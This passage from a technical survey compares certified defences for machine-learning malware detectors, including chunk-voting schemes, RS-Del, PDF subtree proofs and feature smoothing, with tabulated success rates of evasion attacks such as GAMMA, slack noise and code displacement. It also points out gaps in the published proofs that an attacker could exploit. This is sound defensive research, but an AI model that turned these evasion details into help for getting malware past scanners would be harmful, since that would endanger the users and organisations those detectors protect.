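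File length probably explains much of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy. Many programs are far shorter than 2 MB, so their last chunks contain only padding. The models label such chunks nearly at random, and DRSM leaves them out of the vote. A malicious file needs a lead of four votes for even the smallest certificate, so it must have content in at least four chunks, which requires more than 768 KB with 8 chunks and more than about 250 KB with 24. The 256,000-byte program from the earlier example would fill only one of eight chunks, so it could not receive a certificate however confident the model was.

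Harmless files need at least five votes because their lead must exceed four. The 4-chunk version can therefore never certify a harmless file, which helps explain its 12.2% certified accuracy. Dividing the file into more chunks makes shorter files eligible, which may be why certified accuracy rises while ordinary accuracy falls.

### Results for chunks of fixed length

Gibert and colleagues used BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020. They trained on the older files and tested on the most recent. To save computing time, they kept only files up to 1 MB, which left 39,360 harmless and 37,742 malicious programs. They measured the size of the attacker's block as a share of each file's length. The table gives the certified accuracy of MalConv with 512-byte chunks.

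| Block as share of the original file | Overwritten block | Inserted block |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The two columns appear to rest on the same votes. An overwritten chunk reduces the lead by two votes and an added chunk reduces it by one, so inserting 20% of a file's length is about as hard to certify as overwriting 10%. The results are 93.7% for insertion and 93.5% for overwriting. The figures for insertions look stronger because of this difference in counting, not because the classifier is better at recognising inserted material.

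To certify a file against an overwritten block of 40% of its length, about 90% of its chunks must vote correctly, and 62.5% of test files meet that standard. For a 45% block, about 95% of the chunks must vote correctly, and 40.3% of test files meet the standard. The median file is therefore certified against an overwritten block between 40% and 45% of its length. RS-Del's median on Sleipnir2 was about 0.06%, but it covers edits anywhere in the file.

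Shorter chunks usually give better certificates, because they provide more votes. At a block size of 45%, 512-byte chunks certify 40.3% of files, compared with 25.3% for 4,096-byte chunks. Gibert and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-byte program, which has only three 4,096-byte chunks, so a small edit across one boundary could change two votes. With MalConvGCT, a later variant of MalConv, however, 1,024-byte chunks gave higher certified accuracy than 512-byte chunks at every block size tested. The 1,024-byte version also has the best result for insertions of half the file's length, 87.5%.

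These percentages look far better than DRSM's, but the tests were different. Gibert and colleagues scale the edit to the file, so the block in their 10% test is only 1,000 bytes for a 10,000-byte program. DRSM's test uses a 255 KB block for the same program, many times the program's length. The two collections of programs also differ. DRSM's harmless programs came from free download sites, and Saha and colleagues found that a MalConv trained on older collections wrongly flagged 12.2% of them.

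Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, compared both ways of dividing files on the same data. They trained 30 detectors on programs from the original EMBER collection. They did not calculate certificates, because some of the detectors would have needed too much computing power. They compared accuracy on unaltered files using the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The ordinary MalConv scored 0.99, and both chunk versions scored 0.94.

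Chunk certificates take little computation because the votes that decide the verdict also determine the radius. In Gibert and colleagues' tests, MalConv with 512-byte chunks took 0.054 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, about four times as long as MalConv without voting. Certifying a file with RS-Del took about 17 seconds in Huang and colleagues' experiments, though on different hardware. Unlike Gibert and colleagues, Ponte and colleagues found the chunk detectors faster than detectors that read the whole file. They may have used fewer, longer chunks, since they give 32,768 bytes as an example chunk size, and this may explain the difference.

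### Insertions inside a file

The proof for appended content depends on the original chunks staying the same, but an insertion earlier in the file can shift their contents.

DRSM has no correction for this, although Saha and colleagues say their attacker can modify or add bytes in one contiguous portion. Appending to a short file is not a problem, because the new bytes replace padding. But inserting 512 bytes before the first section of a 2 MB program changes the contents of all eight chunks and pushes the last 512 bytes past the cut-off. It also moves some bytes to a model trained on a different part of the file. Most votes might stay the same after such a small shift, but the proof does not guarantee it. In the DRSM experiments, an attack that lengthens the DOS header got 78% of the malware past the 8-chunk version.

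Gibert and colleagues' detector adds zeros to the end of the headers and of each section before dividing the file into chunks. This makes each length a multiple of the chunk size, so every section starts a new chunk. If an attacker adds a section, the other sections still divide into the same chunks, and those chunks get the same votes because one model classifies chunks from every position.

The proof covers content added between sections, in new sections, or at the end of an existing section or the file, but not content added in the middle of a section, which would still shift the rest of that section.

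With 512-byte chunks, the padding often has no effect. If a program's file alignment is 512 bytes, its sections already start on chunk boundaries, and an insertion that respects the alignment moves later sections by a whole number of chunks. Padding matters more with longer chunks, because without it a 512-byte insertion would move everything after it by an eighth of a 4,096-byte chunk. File alignments vary, and Ponte and colleagues found values of up to 4,096 bytes among the programs they used for attacks.

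#### Relying on the attacker's headers

To add the padding, the detector reads where each section begins and ends from the headers, which the attacker controls. If an attacker changes the section table so that the detector finds a boundary in the middle of a section, the detector may add zeros there, which shifts the rest of the section relative to the chunks. A few altered header bytes could therefore change the contents of many chunks, but the formula counts only the bytes in the inserted block.

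Windows would refuse to run some programs with such a table. However, tools sometimes interpret PE files differently, and Saha and colleagues based one of their attacks on a study of those differences. The certificate for insertions therefore needs the extra assumption that the detector finds the same boundaries in the original sections before and after the attack. The certificate for overwriting also needs this assumption if the block includes the section table. Cutting chunks at fixed positions in the file removes the need for the assumption but loses the protection against shifts.

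#### A missing vote in the proof

Gibert and colleagues' published condition for insertions is also too weak by at least one vote. It allows for one existing chunk that the new content may partly fill, plus ⌈p/z⌉ new chunks, and counts one vote for each. But the lead falls by two if the existing chunk switches from malicious to harmless.

Shortening the 500-chunk file by one byte produces a counterexample. The last chunk now has 511 bytes, and all 500 chunks still vote malicious. The published condition still covers an appended block of 255,488 bytes. The first appended byte completes the last original chunk, and the rest form 499 new chunks. If the attacker makes the completed chunk and all the new ones vote harmless, the vote is 499 malicious to 500 harmless, and the detector labels the file harmless.

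Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 corrects the proof for appended content. Adding a section can cause the same problem even when every chunk is full, because the section's entry in the section table changes a header chunk. Each additional existing chunk that the edit changes raises the required lead by two votes.

The correction has little effect on the reported results. With the extra vote, the condition for an insertion is almost the same as for overwriting a block half as long, so the overwriting results give a good estimate of the corrected figures. Certified accuracy falls from 85.6% to about 85.2% for insertions of half the file's length, and from 43.1% to about 40.3% for insertions of 90%. Very short files lose proportionately more because one vote is a larger share of their total.

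### Added content as large as the file

A detector that uses a majority vote can't guarantee detection once the attacker adds as many bytes as the original file contains, even if it classifies every original chunk correctly. The added chunks can match the original ones in number, and a slightly larger addition can outvote them. Certified accuracy is therefore 0% for insertions equal to the file's length, for every network and chunk size that Gibert and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows how the detector works could exploit this.

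For the 256,000-byte program, the attacker would need to add about 250 KB of material that the model classifies as harmless. In bytes, the guarantee is weakest for the smallest programs. A 20,000-byte program has 40 chunks of 512 bytes, and adding 20 KB of such material is enough to outvote them.

Lowering the share of votes needed to flag a file would raise this limit. Let θ be that share, and suppose that all N original chunks vote malicious. An attacker who appends k chunks of harmless material leaves the malicious share at N/(N + k), so the file remains flagged as long as

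k ≤ N(1/θ − 1).

With θ at 10%, the 500-chunk file would withstand 4,500 added chunks, or about 2.3 MB. That is nine times its own length.

The detector would also raise more false alarms, because it would flag any harmless file in which a tenth of the chunks were labeled malicious. In the results for 512-byte chunks, more than a third of test files had fewer than about 90% correct votes. If harmless files were classified no more accurately than the rest, a 10% threshold would flag over a third of them. A stricter base classifier would reduce the false alarms, as it did for RS-Del, but it would also label fewer chunks of malicious files as malicious.

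Both groups use a simple majority vote and do not set the detector to a fixed false positive rate. Ponte and colleagues adjusted their other detectors to a rate of 1%, but not the certifiable ones, because they thought changing the output might interfere with certification. RS-Del shows that a detector can use a different threshold and keep its certificate if the proof uses the same threshold. The certified accuracies for chunk detectors are therefore not directly comparable with RS-Del's, which Huang and colleagues measured at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

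## Proofs about PDF branches and about feature vectors

Chen and colleagues proved a guarantee for PDFs that, unlike a chunk certificate, does not depend on how much an attacker adds. It can cover a malicious document with one extra page or ten thousand, as long as all the additions are in the same top-level branch of the document's object tree.

### Counting changed branches

Subtree distance counts the differing branches directly under the root, and Chen and colleagues' dataset has 42 possible branches. (Their set formula for the distance, read literally, would count an altered branch twice, once in its old form and once in its new one. Their examples count it once.)

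The proofs concern two properties. Under the insertion property at distance one, an attacker cannot change a malicious verdict to a harmless one by inserting anything in a single branch. The deletion property is the same guarantee for removing any part of a single branch.

The malicious PDF from the first section has three branches:

```
Root
├── Type
├── Pages
│   ├── Type
│   ├── Count
│   └── Kids (one page)
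└── OpenAction
    ├── S (marks the action as JavaScript)
    └── JS (the exploit, with its Filter and Length fields)
```

| Edit | Branches changed | Property that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Add 12,188 objects under Pages | 1 | Insertion, distance 1 |
| Add a new Metadata branch | 1 | Insertion, distance 1 |
| Add pages and a Metadata branch | 2 | Only insertion at a larger distance |
| Delete the script's Length field | 1 | Deletion, distance 1 |
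| Delete the Length field and the page Count | 2 | Only deletion at distance 2 |
| Delete the Length field and add another field beside it | 1 | None |
| Delete the Length field and add a page | 2 | None |

The first edit is a real one. Chen and colleagues used it to show that a malicious PDF could get past Gmail's scanner.

The proofs do not cover the last two edits because each proof allows only insertions or only deletions. Chen and colleagues left out replacement, saying it can often be viewed as a combination of the two. But separate proofs for insertion and deletion do not cover both together, because the insertion proof applies only to additions to the original file.

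The distance also depends on the tree and only indirectly on the attacker's edits. The tree keeps only the shortest path to each object, so a new reference under Metadata could give an object deep inside Pages a shorter path and move it to the Metadata branch. One insertion would then change two branches.

### From bounds on the network to a proof

Chen and colleagues' detector is a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. Its input is a list of 3,514 Hidost features, each 1 if its path is present and 0 if it is absent. The features for one branch are next to each other in the list.

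If an attacker inserts material under Pages, any Pages feature that is 0 may become 1, those already at 1 stay there, and all other features keep their values. This one branch allows up to 2^1,195 possible inputs, too many to test separately. The proof therefore treats each changeable feature as a range from 0 to 1 and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take. If the malicious score stays above the harmless score over the whole final range, no insertion in that branch can change the verdict.

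Ranges calculated separately for each unit can be much too wide. Suppose two units pass on the value of the same feature, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but subtracting two separate ranges of 0 to 1 gives a range of −1 to 1. Chen and colleagues use symbolic interval analysis, which tracks how units depend on the inputs, so the two copies cancel. Where a unit's response bends, the method encloses it between two straight lines, so the final range can still be too wide but is never too narrow.

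For the insertion property, the analysis has to succeed on all 42 possible branches. For deletion, it checks only the branches that the file has, an average of about 4.6 per malicious PDF based on the number of checks Chen and colleagues report. Deleting from two branches can therefore affect nearly half the branches of a typical file.

An ordinary network fails these tests for insertion, so Chen and colleagues also use the analysis in training. At each step they adjust the network to reduce the sum of its ordinary error and its worst-case error within the permitted range.

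### Results for each property

The tests used 3,416 malicious PDFs from Contagio, a public malware collection. The table shows verified robust accuracy for the main networks, each trained for the properties in the first column.

| Properties used in training | False positive rate | Deletion, 1 branch | Insertion, 1 branch | Deletion, 2 branches | Insertion, 41 branches | Insertion, 42 branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
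| None | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| Deletion and insertion, 1 branch | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% | 0% |
| Deletion, 2 branches | 1.04% | 99.94% | 0% | 99.77% | 0% | 0% |
| Insertion, 41 branches | 2.30% | 18.00% | 92.21% | 9.84% | 99.91% | 99.91% |
| Insertion, 42 branches | 1.93% | 62.68% | 91.86% | 6.12% | 99.21% | 99.21% |
| Deletion and insertion, 1 branch; insertion, 42 branches | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.96% | 88.99% |

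Chen and colleagues' main result is the network in the second row, which has an ordinary accuracy of 99.74%. Its average verified robust accuracy, 92.27%, is the mean over the first three properties. (The paper's conclusion gives the 99.68% for insertion and the 85.28% for deletion, but in the detailed results both figures are for deletion.) The share of files that are safe against all three kinds of edit is lower than this average, between about 77% and 85% depending on how much the failures overlap.

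The insertion figure probably matters most in practice. He et al. observe that current attacks that query a detector mostly insert harmless dummy features and leave the malicious ones intact. The ordinary network has no verified protection against insertions in one branch, despite its 99.95% accuracy.

These figures are lower bounds, and some are loose. Chen and colleagues used the network's gradients to search for evasive feature vectors within the same limits. Against the main network, the search succeeded on 0.03% of files for one-branch insertion, so the true share of robust files is between 91.86% and 99.97%. For deletion from two branches, it is between 85.28% and 91.04%. At 41 and 42 branches, the search succeeded on every file, so the network is not robust on any of them and the zeros there are exact.

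The network trained only for 42 branches is another sign that the analysis is loose. The insertions allowed at distance 42 include those in a single branch, so this network must withstand one-branch insertions on at least 99.21% of files, but the analysis verified this for only 91.86%.

#### The price of larger distances

Distance 42 allows any additions anywhere in the document, with no limit on size. The network in the last row keeps its verdict on 89% of malicious PDFs under that condition, which no majority vote over chunks can do for executables. (Monotone classifiers, whose malice score can never fall when a feature value rises, reach 99% on the same property but verify under 9% of files against deletion from one branch.)

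Training for these properties causes more false alarms, because heavily altered malware resembles harmless documents. Of the 2,698 harmless PDFs in the test set, the ordinary network wrongly flagged about 2, the main network about 15 and the network in the last row about 51. Training for one property can also weaken another. Training for one-branch insertion alone reduced the verified figure for one-branch deletion from 90% to 46%.

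Contagio is an old and apparently easy collection, since even the network that was not trained for robustness makes almost no mistakes on it. The false positive rates could be higher on the documents that a mail service scans today.

#### Deleting branches and taking a vote

Chen and colleagues also built a detector that works much like RS-Del but deletes branches instead of bytes. It removes each branch of a PDF in turn, classifies what remains and flags the file if any of these versions appears malicious. If an attacker adds a branch to a malicious PDF, one of the versions is the original malicious file. Chen and colleagues report 99.97% verified robust accuracy for one-branch insertion, at a false positive rate of 0.26%.

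That figure is the detector's ordinary accuracy on malicious files, which Chen and colleagues carry over because they regard the property as built into the design. Their argument works for a new branch if the base classifier flags the original file, but it does not work in general for additions to an existing branch. If the attacker adds material to OpenAction, for example, the version with OpenAction deleted also lacks the exploit, and every other version still contains the added material. A full proof would need the base classifier to flag the original file whichever single branch is deleted.

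#### What the features leave out

Hidost features do not depend on what is stored at a path, so an attacker can completely rewrite the exploit's JavaScript without changing the feature vector or the verdict, whether or not the verdict is certified. The detector also gives the same verdict to a document with a malicious script and one with a harmless script if both have the same paths.

The five properties also cover only edits to a malicious PDF, so they exclude attacks that insert an exploit into a harmless document.

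### Smoothing with constraints on the features

*CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024) certifies a PDF detector by smoothing its features. Giri and colleagues say the smoothing is constrained on the features, with priorities set by Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. They list the method as a defence against attacks on both real files and feature vectors. They give neither a certified radius nor its unit, so their account cannot be used to compare CertRob with subtree distance or to work out how many added pages it would withstand.

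In *Certified Robustness of Malware Deep Learning Identification Model Based on Random Smoothing*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2023) also restrict the noise, arguing that adding it to every feature can produce samples that no longer represent working malware. They add Bernoulli noise, which takes one of two values at random, only to features that the malicious function does not need. A proof based on votes over these noisy samples can cover changes to those features only, which is reasonable if the attacker has to leave the others unchanged.

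On three datasets, Luo and colleagues' average certified radius was 4.37, 2.67 and 2.72 times that of a comparison method. The new proof is therefore tighter, but the ratios don't establish whether either radius is large enough to cover an added section or a hundred new imports. That depends on how far each edit moves the feature vector.

### A radius of 0.3 among EMBER features

The certificate that Giri and colleagues calculate for Windows programs shows how much depends on that conversion. They use a formula developed for images:

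R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the random noise, p is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The verdict is supposed to hold for every feature vector within a straight-line distance R of the original.

Giri and colleagues use a σ of 0.3 and 50 votes, with a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if all 50 votes agree, p is only about 0.82 to 0.84, depending on how one reads the confidence level, and R is between 0.28 and 0.30. With 4,000 votes, as in RS-Del, the maximum R would rise to about 0.85.

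They also describe searching for the largest σ that keeps p above one half. This does not find the largest radius, because Φ⁻¹(p) approaches zero as p approaches one half.

#### One appended byte

Whether 0.3 is large depends on the scale of the features. Giri and colleagues do not describe rescaling the EMBER features, and their decision trees do not need rescaled inputs.

Many EMBER features are whole numbers, including the file's size in bytes and the number of readable strings. Appending one byte raises the file size by 1, which moves the feature vector by at least 1. That exceeds the largest possible radius, as does every other edit that changes the file's length. RS-Del's certificates are small, but they allow over a hundred appended bytes.

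Other features are fractions, such as each byte value's share of the file, and for these the same radius allows large edits. Replacing one byte value with another in a tenth of the file moves the shares by a distance of only 0.14. A large overwrite could therefore stay inside the radius if these were the only features, but it would probably also change a count and so fall outside.

The noise has the same problem, because 0.3 is negligible next to a file size of 256,000 but about 77 times the average share of a byte value (1/256).

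Rescaling the features would change the meaning of the radius. If each feature were divided by its standard deviation, and file sizes had a standard deviation of 1 MB, a distance of 0.3 would correspond to 300 KB of extra length. The appended bytes would also change other features, so the real allowance would be smaller, but the same published radius could still allow hundreds of thousands of times more extra length than it would without rescaling.

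#### Noise on some features only

A more basic problem is that the formula assumes every feature receives independent Gaussian noise, whereas Giri and colleagues' method adds noise to only a tenth of the features in the groups that a vote does not set to zero. If the method chooses these features at random, any given feature is set to zero in 20% of the votes, receives noise in 8% and stays exactly as the attacker left it in the other 72%.

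A small example shows how the certificate can fail. Suppose the base classifier makes a single test, as a very simple decision tree might, and votes malicious if a certain feature is below 0.505. If the feature is 0.500 in the original file, about 96% of the votes are malicious, since only noise can push the value over the threshold. With 48 malicious votes out of 50, the formula gives a radius of more than 0.2. The attacker then moves the feature to 0.510. In 72% of the votes the classifier receives exactly this value and votes harmless, so a change of 0.01 flips the verdict.

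Setting groups to zero provides some protection. As with RS-Del, an edit can at worst reverse every vote it can affect. Even an edit to one feature is hidden from the classifier in only 20% of the votes, and noise can disguise a very small change in another 8%. The largest malicious share that a unanimous vote can guarantee after an edit is therefore 28%, which is less than a majority. A proof that uses only the vote share cannot establish any positive radius with these settings, however the features are scaled.

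One repair would be to add noise to every feature, which would satisfy the formula's assumption. The features would then need rescaling for the radius to be useful. Another would be to set more than half of the groups to zero in each vote and count how many groups an attacker may change. This would produce a certificate more like those for chunks, but an appended block changes the file size, the byte frequencies and the section data together, so it could affect several groups at once.

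Giri and colleagues also tried smoothing with MalConv, adding noise to the eight numbers that represent each byte. The Gaussian formula fits this version better if the noise is added to all of those numbers. The radius would then be a distance between byte representations, and the number of bytes it covers would depend on how far apart training had placed those representations. Giri and colleagues report the detector's accuracy on randomly corrupted bytes but no certified number of bytes.

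### The test with rewritten malware

Giri and colleagues tested their EMBER detector on malware they had altered with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions while preserving its behaviour. Such edits are far more realistic than random noise, and they present their certificate as a defence against them.

| Test on rewritten malware | Recall without smoothing | Recall with smoothing |
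|---|---|---|
| Rewriting only | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| Rewriting plus noise in 10% of feature groups | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| Rewriting plus noise in 40% of feature groups | 84.14% | 99.60% |

The undefended model's recall, the share of malware it catches, was 99.80% on the rewritten files and 99.77% on the unaltered test set. Rewriting alone therefore left the defence almost no errors to correct, and the two models differ by about three files in 5,000. The undefended model's losses appear only after Giri and colleagues add synthetic noise to the feature vectors, although they conclude that metamorphic changes significantly degrade it.

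The smoothed model does better under that noise, which is unsurprising because it was trained with the same kind of noise. An attacker would choose changes that lower the score, not random ones, and would need a working file that produces the resulting vector.

It is also unclear from the test whether the certificates covered any of the rewritten files. Giri and colleagues report a cosine similarity of over 99% for most pairs of original and rewritten files. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, so vectors with some very large features can have a high similarity and still be far apart. File size alone would give the vector for a 256,000-byte program a length of roughly 256,000, and two vectors of that length with a similarity of 99% are about 36,000 apart.

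The useful measurement would compare how far each rewritten file moved with the certified radius of its original. Chen and colleagues don't need this comparison because they start from an edit to the document and work out which features it can change. *Certifiably Robust Malware Detectors by Design* (2025) also starts from the transformations that keep malware working, and builds the guarantee into the detector's architecture.

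## Laboratory attacks on executables and how many bytes they change

Huang and colleagues measured the edit distance, in bytes, between 500 malicious programs from Sleipnir2 and the versions altered by five published attacks. The table gives the medians. The last column compares each median with the size of a 256,000-byte program, which is close to the typical size in that collection.

| Attack | What changes in the file | Median edit distance | Share of a 256,000-byte program |
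|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | Section names, the checksum, debug information and similar fields | 17 bytes | 0.007% |
| DOS header | Bytes that modern Windows ignores | 58 bytes | 0.02% |
| Code displacement | Pieces of code move to a new section, and instructions with no effect fill the gaps | 17.2 KB | 7% |
| Slack and overlay noise | Unused bytes between sections or after the last one | 34.7 KB | 14% |
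| GAMMA | New sections with content from harmless programs | 2.10 MB | 820% |

The DOS-header figure is 58 bytes because that is the space available between the letters MZ and the pointer to the PE header.

The other figures show how much the attacks changed, which may be more than evasion required. Huang and colleagues set no limit on the number of edits. Code displacement, slack noise and GAMMA stopped once the verdict changed, but the header attacks had no early stop.

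### Setting the attacks beside the certificates

The next table compares these medians with two certificates. The first is RS-Del's at a deletion rate of 99.5%, which has a median radius of 137 bytes. The second comes from a vote among 500 chunks of 512 bytes, all classified as malicious, as in the earlier 256,000-byte example.

| Attack | Edits anywhere (RS-Del) | Edits in blocks (500 chunks) |
|---|---|---|
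| Header fields | Covered: 17 bytes is within the radius | Covered: at most 17 chunks change |
| DOS header | Covered: 58 bytes is within the radius | Covered: the whole block is in the first chunk |
| Code displacement | Not covered: about 125 times the radius | Partly covered: depends on how many chunks contain altered code |
| Slack and overlay noise | Not covered: about 250 times the radius | Covered: a few blocks touch about 80 chunks |
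| GAMMA | Not covered: about 15,000 times the radius | Not covered: over 4,000 new chunks can outvote the original 500 |

Whether code displacement can change the verdict of a chunk-based detector depends on how the edits are spread across chunks, as well as on the edit distance. A single block of 17.2 KB would touch at most 35 chunks, far too few to change the verdict. But the attack alters code in many places, and changing 69 bytes in each of 250 chunks, about the same total, could take away half the votes.

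The last column describes a file that is easier to certify than many programs, which are shorter or have less one-sided votes. The entries also assume that the detector still finds the same section boundaries after the attacker edits the headers. DRSM's eight-chunk version cannot certify a program of this size against any of the five attacks.

### Attacks on RS-Del

Huang and colleagues also recorded how often the attacks worked. They attacked a version of RS-Del that deletes 97% of the bytes and, to save time, used 100 thinned copies for the vote instead of 1,000. An attack counted as successful if at least one of its five tries on a program worked. Some attackers knew the model's internals, while others could only submit files and see the resulting scores.

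The table's last column covers transferred files, which the attacker prepared against the ordinary MalConv and then submitted to RS-Del. Each cell gives the success rate on about 500 programs from Sleipnir2, then the rate on about 100 from VTFeed.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Ordinary MalConv | RS-Del, direct attack | RS-Del, transferred files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | Queries | 0.6% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
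| DOS header | Queries | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Code displacement | Queries | 0.8% / 10.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Code displacement | Full knowledge | 73.8% / 94.1% | 56.7% / 74.5% | 0.4% / 0% |
| Slack and overlay noise | Full knowledge | 57.9% / 96.0% | 85.3% / 43.9% | 2.9% / 1.0% |
| GAMMA | Queries | 99.2% / 76.2% | 54.1% / 100% | 99.6% / 100% |

The two header attacks are the only ones small enough for RS-Del's certificates. They almost never worked on the undefended model, so their failure against RS-Del is not evidence that smoothing helped. The RS-Del model they were tested on used 97% deletion, where the certified radius can't exceed 22 bytes, so the 58-byte edits were outside its certificates. Huang and colleagues say these attacks tend to fall within their certificates, which is true of the 99.5% version.

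The larger attacks often succeeded, and the results depend heavily on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. Attacks with full knowledge of the model normally use gradients, which show how its score responds to changes in the input. RS-Del blocks the standard version because it deletes bytes before the layer where the attack needs gradients, and because a vote count has no useful gradient. Huang and colleagues adapted the attacks by moving the deletion after that layer and averaging scores instead of counting votes. On Sleipnir2, slack noise then succeeded on 85.3% of programs, compared with 2.9% for transferred files, so a test with transferred files alone would have made RS-Del look nearly immune.

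GAMMA shows the opposite pattern on Sleipnir2, where the direct attack succeeded on 54.1% of programs and the transferred files on 99.6%. The direct attack probably did worse because its search was weak, and an attacker who developed the files against an ordinary MalConv would do much better. Huang and colleagues suggest that GAMMA and slack noise overwhelm the malicious signal, much as spammers add ordinary words to get past a filter. When GAMMA adds 2.1 MB to a 256,000-byte program, about 89% of the bytes in each thinned copy come from the attacker.

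Outside the certified radius, smoothing helped in some cases and hurt in others. It reduced the success rate of code displacement by 17 to 20 percentage points. On Sleipnir2, it made the detector weaker against slack noise but stronger against GAMMA's direct attack, and on VTFeed these effects were reversed.

### Nine attacks on DRSM

Saha and colleagues classified nine attacks by how well they fit DRSM's threat model, in which edits are confined to one contiguous block. They ran each attack on 200 malicious programs that the target model had classified correctly. All the attacks used full knowledge of the model except GAMMA, which used queries.

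| Attack | Fit to the threat model | Ordinary MalConv | 4 chunks | 8 chunks | 12 chunks | 24 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended noise | Full | 82.5% | 10% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Longer DOS header | Full | 98% | 72% | 78% | 12.5% | 1% |
| DOS header, part overwritten | Full | 16.5% | 7.5% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| DOS header, fully overwritten | Full | 49.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Slack noise | Partial | 79.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1% | 1% |
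| Header fields | Partial | 26.5% | 10% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| GAMMA | Partial | 24% | 4% | 1.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Code displacement | None | 89.5% | 42% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 1% |
| In-place code changes | None | 18% | 9.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |

The last attack replaces instructions with equivalent ones, swaps registers and reorders operations. The file usually stays the same length, but the changes may be anywhere in the code.

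An attack could fit the threat model and still succeed. Lengthening the DOS header usually evaded the 4-chunk and 8-chunk versions, but it also shifts the later bytes, which DRSM's proof does not cover. Overwriting the DOS header is a clearer test because it shifts no bytes and changes only the first chunk, so it can change only one vote. It still flipped the verdict on 41.5% of programs in both versions.

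None of those programs could have had a certificate, because one changed vote cannot reverse the four-vote lead that a certificate requires. Many were probably short programs with content in only one chunk, so the verdict depended on the first chunk alone. That can't fully explain the attack's success, because a program under 128 KB also has just one vote in the 16-chunk version, where the same attack succeeded only 1% of the time.

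The proof does not cover the two attacks on code, but the detector often withstood them. The success rate of code displacement fell from 89.5% against the ordinary MalConv to 1% against the detector with 20 or 24 chunks. Saha and colleagues suggest that the altered code is spread over several chunks and influences each vote less than it would a single verdict on the whole file.

That result holds only for the attacks Saha and colleagues ran. They limited displacement to 1% of the file's size and capped appended and slack noise at 10 KB. The vote has no gradient, so they computed gradients through the base classifiers for the attacks that needed them. An attacker who spread a larger budget over just enough chunks to win the vote might do better. A detector that flags too many files will also resist attacks well, and the 24-chunk version classifies only 90.2% of unaltered files correctly. Their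 accuracy figures do not separate false alarms from missed malware, so they can't show how much flagging too many files explains the attacks' low success rates.

### Insertions with proved and observed results side by side

Gibert and colleagues report both the observed results and the proven guarantees for the same attacks. They tested 500 malicious programs of up to 1 MB, using a genetic algorithm guided by the detector's scores to choose the added bytes. The table shows the share of programs that each detector still flagged. All the detectors use MalConv, and the chunks are 512 bytes long.

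| Attack | Ordinary MalConv | Random deletion | Chunks, observed | Chunks, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% | – |
| 5,000 bytes in slack space and at the end | 87.4% | 82.6% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| 10,000 bytes in slack space and at the end | 85.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 1,024 bytes before the first section | 42.0% | 86.6% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 4,096 bytes before the first section | 35.6% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
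| GAMMA, ten new sections | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Larger gaps between sections | 22.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| All of these methods combined | 33.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

Inserting 1,024 bytes near the front did far more damage to the ordinary MalConv than adding 10,000 bytes elsewhere. This may be because MalConv reads consecutive windows of 500 bytes, so shifting a program by 1,024 bytes also changes which of its own bytes share a window.

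An insertion of this size is more than seven times RS-Del's median radius at the 99.5% rate, but it can affect only a few 512-byte chunks. The chunk certificates help most against edits of roughly one to ten kilobytes in a few places. These edits are large enough to fool an ordinary detector, but the proof still covers them on nearly every file.

For the combined attack, the detector flagged 484 of the 500 programs before the attack and 426 after it, so the search evaded detection on 58. The proof guarantees 408, which means that an attacker using the same amounts of added content could have evaded it on at most 76, however clever the choice of bytes. The true worst case is somewhere between 58 and 76. (The certified figures are subject to the two caveats given earlier, the missing vote and the reliance on section boundaries.)

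The difference between measured and guaranteed detection can be larger with other networks. With MalConvGCT and 2,048-byte chunks, the detector still flagged 83.0% of programs after the combined attack, but the proof guarantees only 69.6%.

#### Two comparisons that need care

The random-deletion column is weak evidence about RS-Del as Huang and colleagues designed it. Gibert and colleagues report removing 3% of the bytes and call this the original setting, but Huang and colleagues removed 97% in their attack tests. At a 3% deletion rate, RS-Del's formula gives a maximum radius of log 0.5 / log 0.03, or about 0.2, which rounds down to zero bytes. If the reported setting is correct, the detector in this column had no certificate. It also voted on only 20 reduced copies.

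The GAMMA attacks in this table also differ in size. Gibert and colleagues wanted to limit the added content to twice the program's size, but it is unclear whether their formula does that. Their certified result of 93.4% is close to the full test set's result for insertions of 20% of the file's length, which suggests that most of the additions were much smaller than the intended limit. Huang and colleagues' median of 2.10 MB, by contrast, is about eight times the length of a typical program.

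Gibert and colleagues tested larger additions separately. Once the added harmless content was at least as long as the original program, it reached the limit of the proof, and the chunk detectors' observed accuracy also fell significantly.

### How far the result depends on the search

GAMMA's success rate against undefended MalConv ranges from 24% to 99% across four studies. One of these, *MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020), compared several attack tools.

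| Study | Programs | Feedback to the attacker | Limit on the search | GAMMA's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 200 | Verdict only | 20 rounds | 24% |
| Song and colleagues | 5,000 | Verdict only | 60 attempts | 63.6% |
| Gibert and colleagues | 500 | Scores | 50 rounds | about 72% |
| Huang and colleagues | about 100 (VTFeed) | Scores | 200 rounds, five runs | 76.2% |
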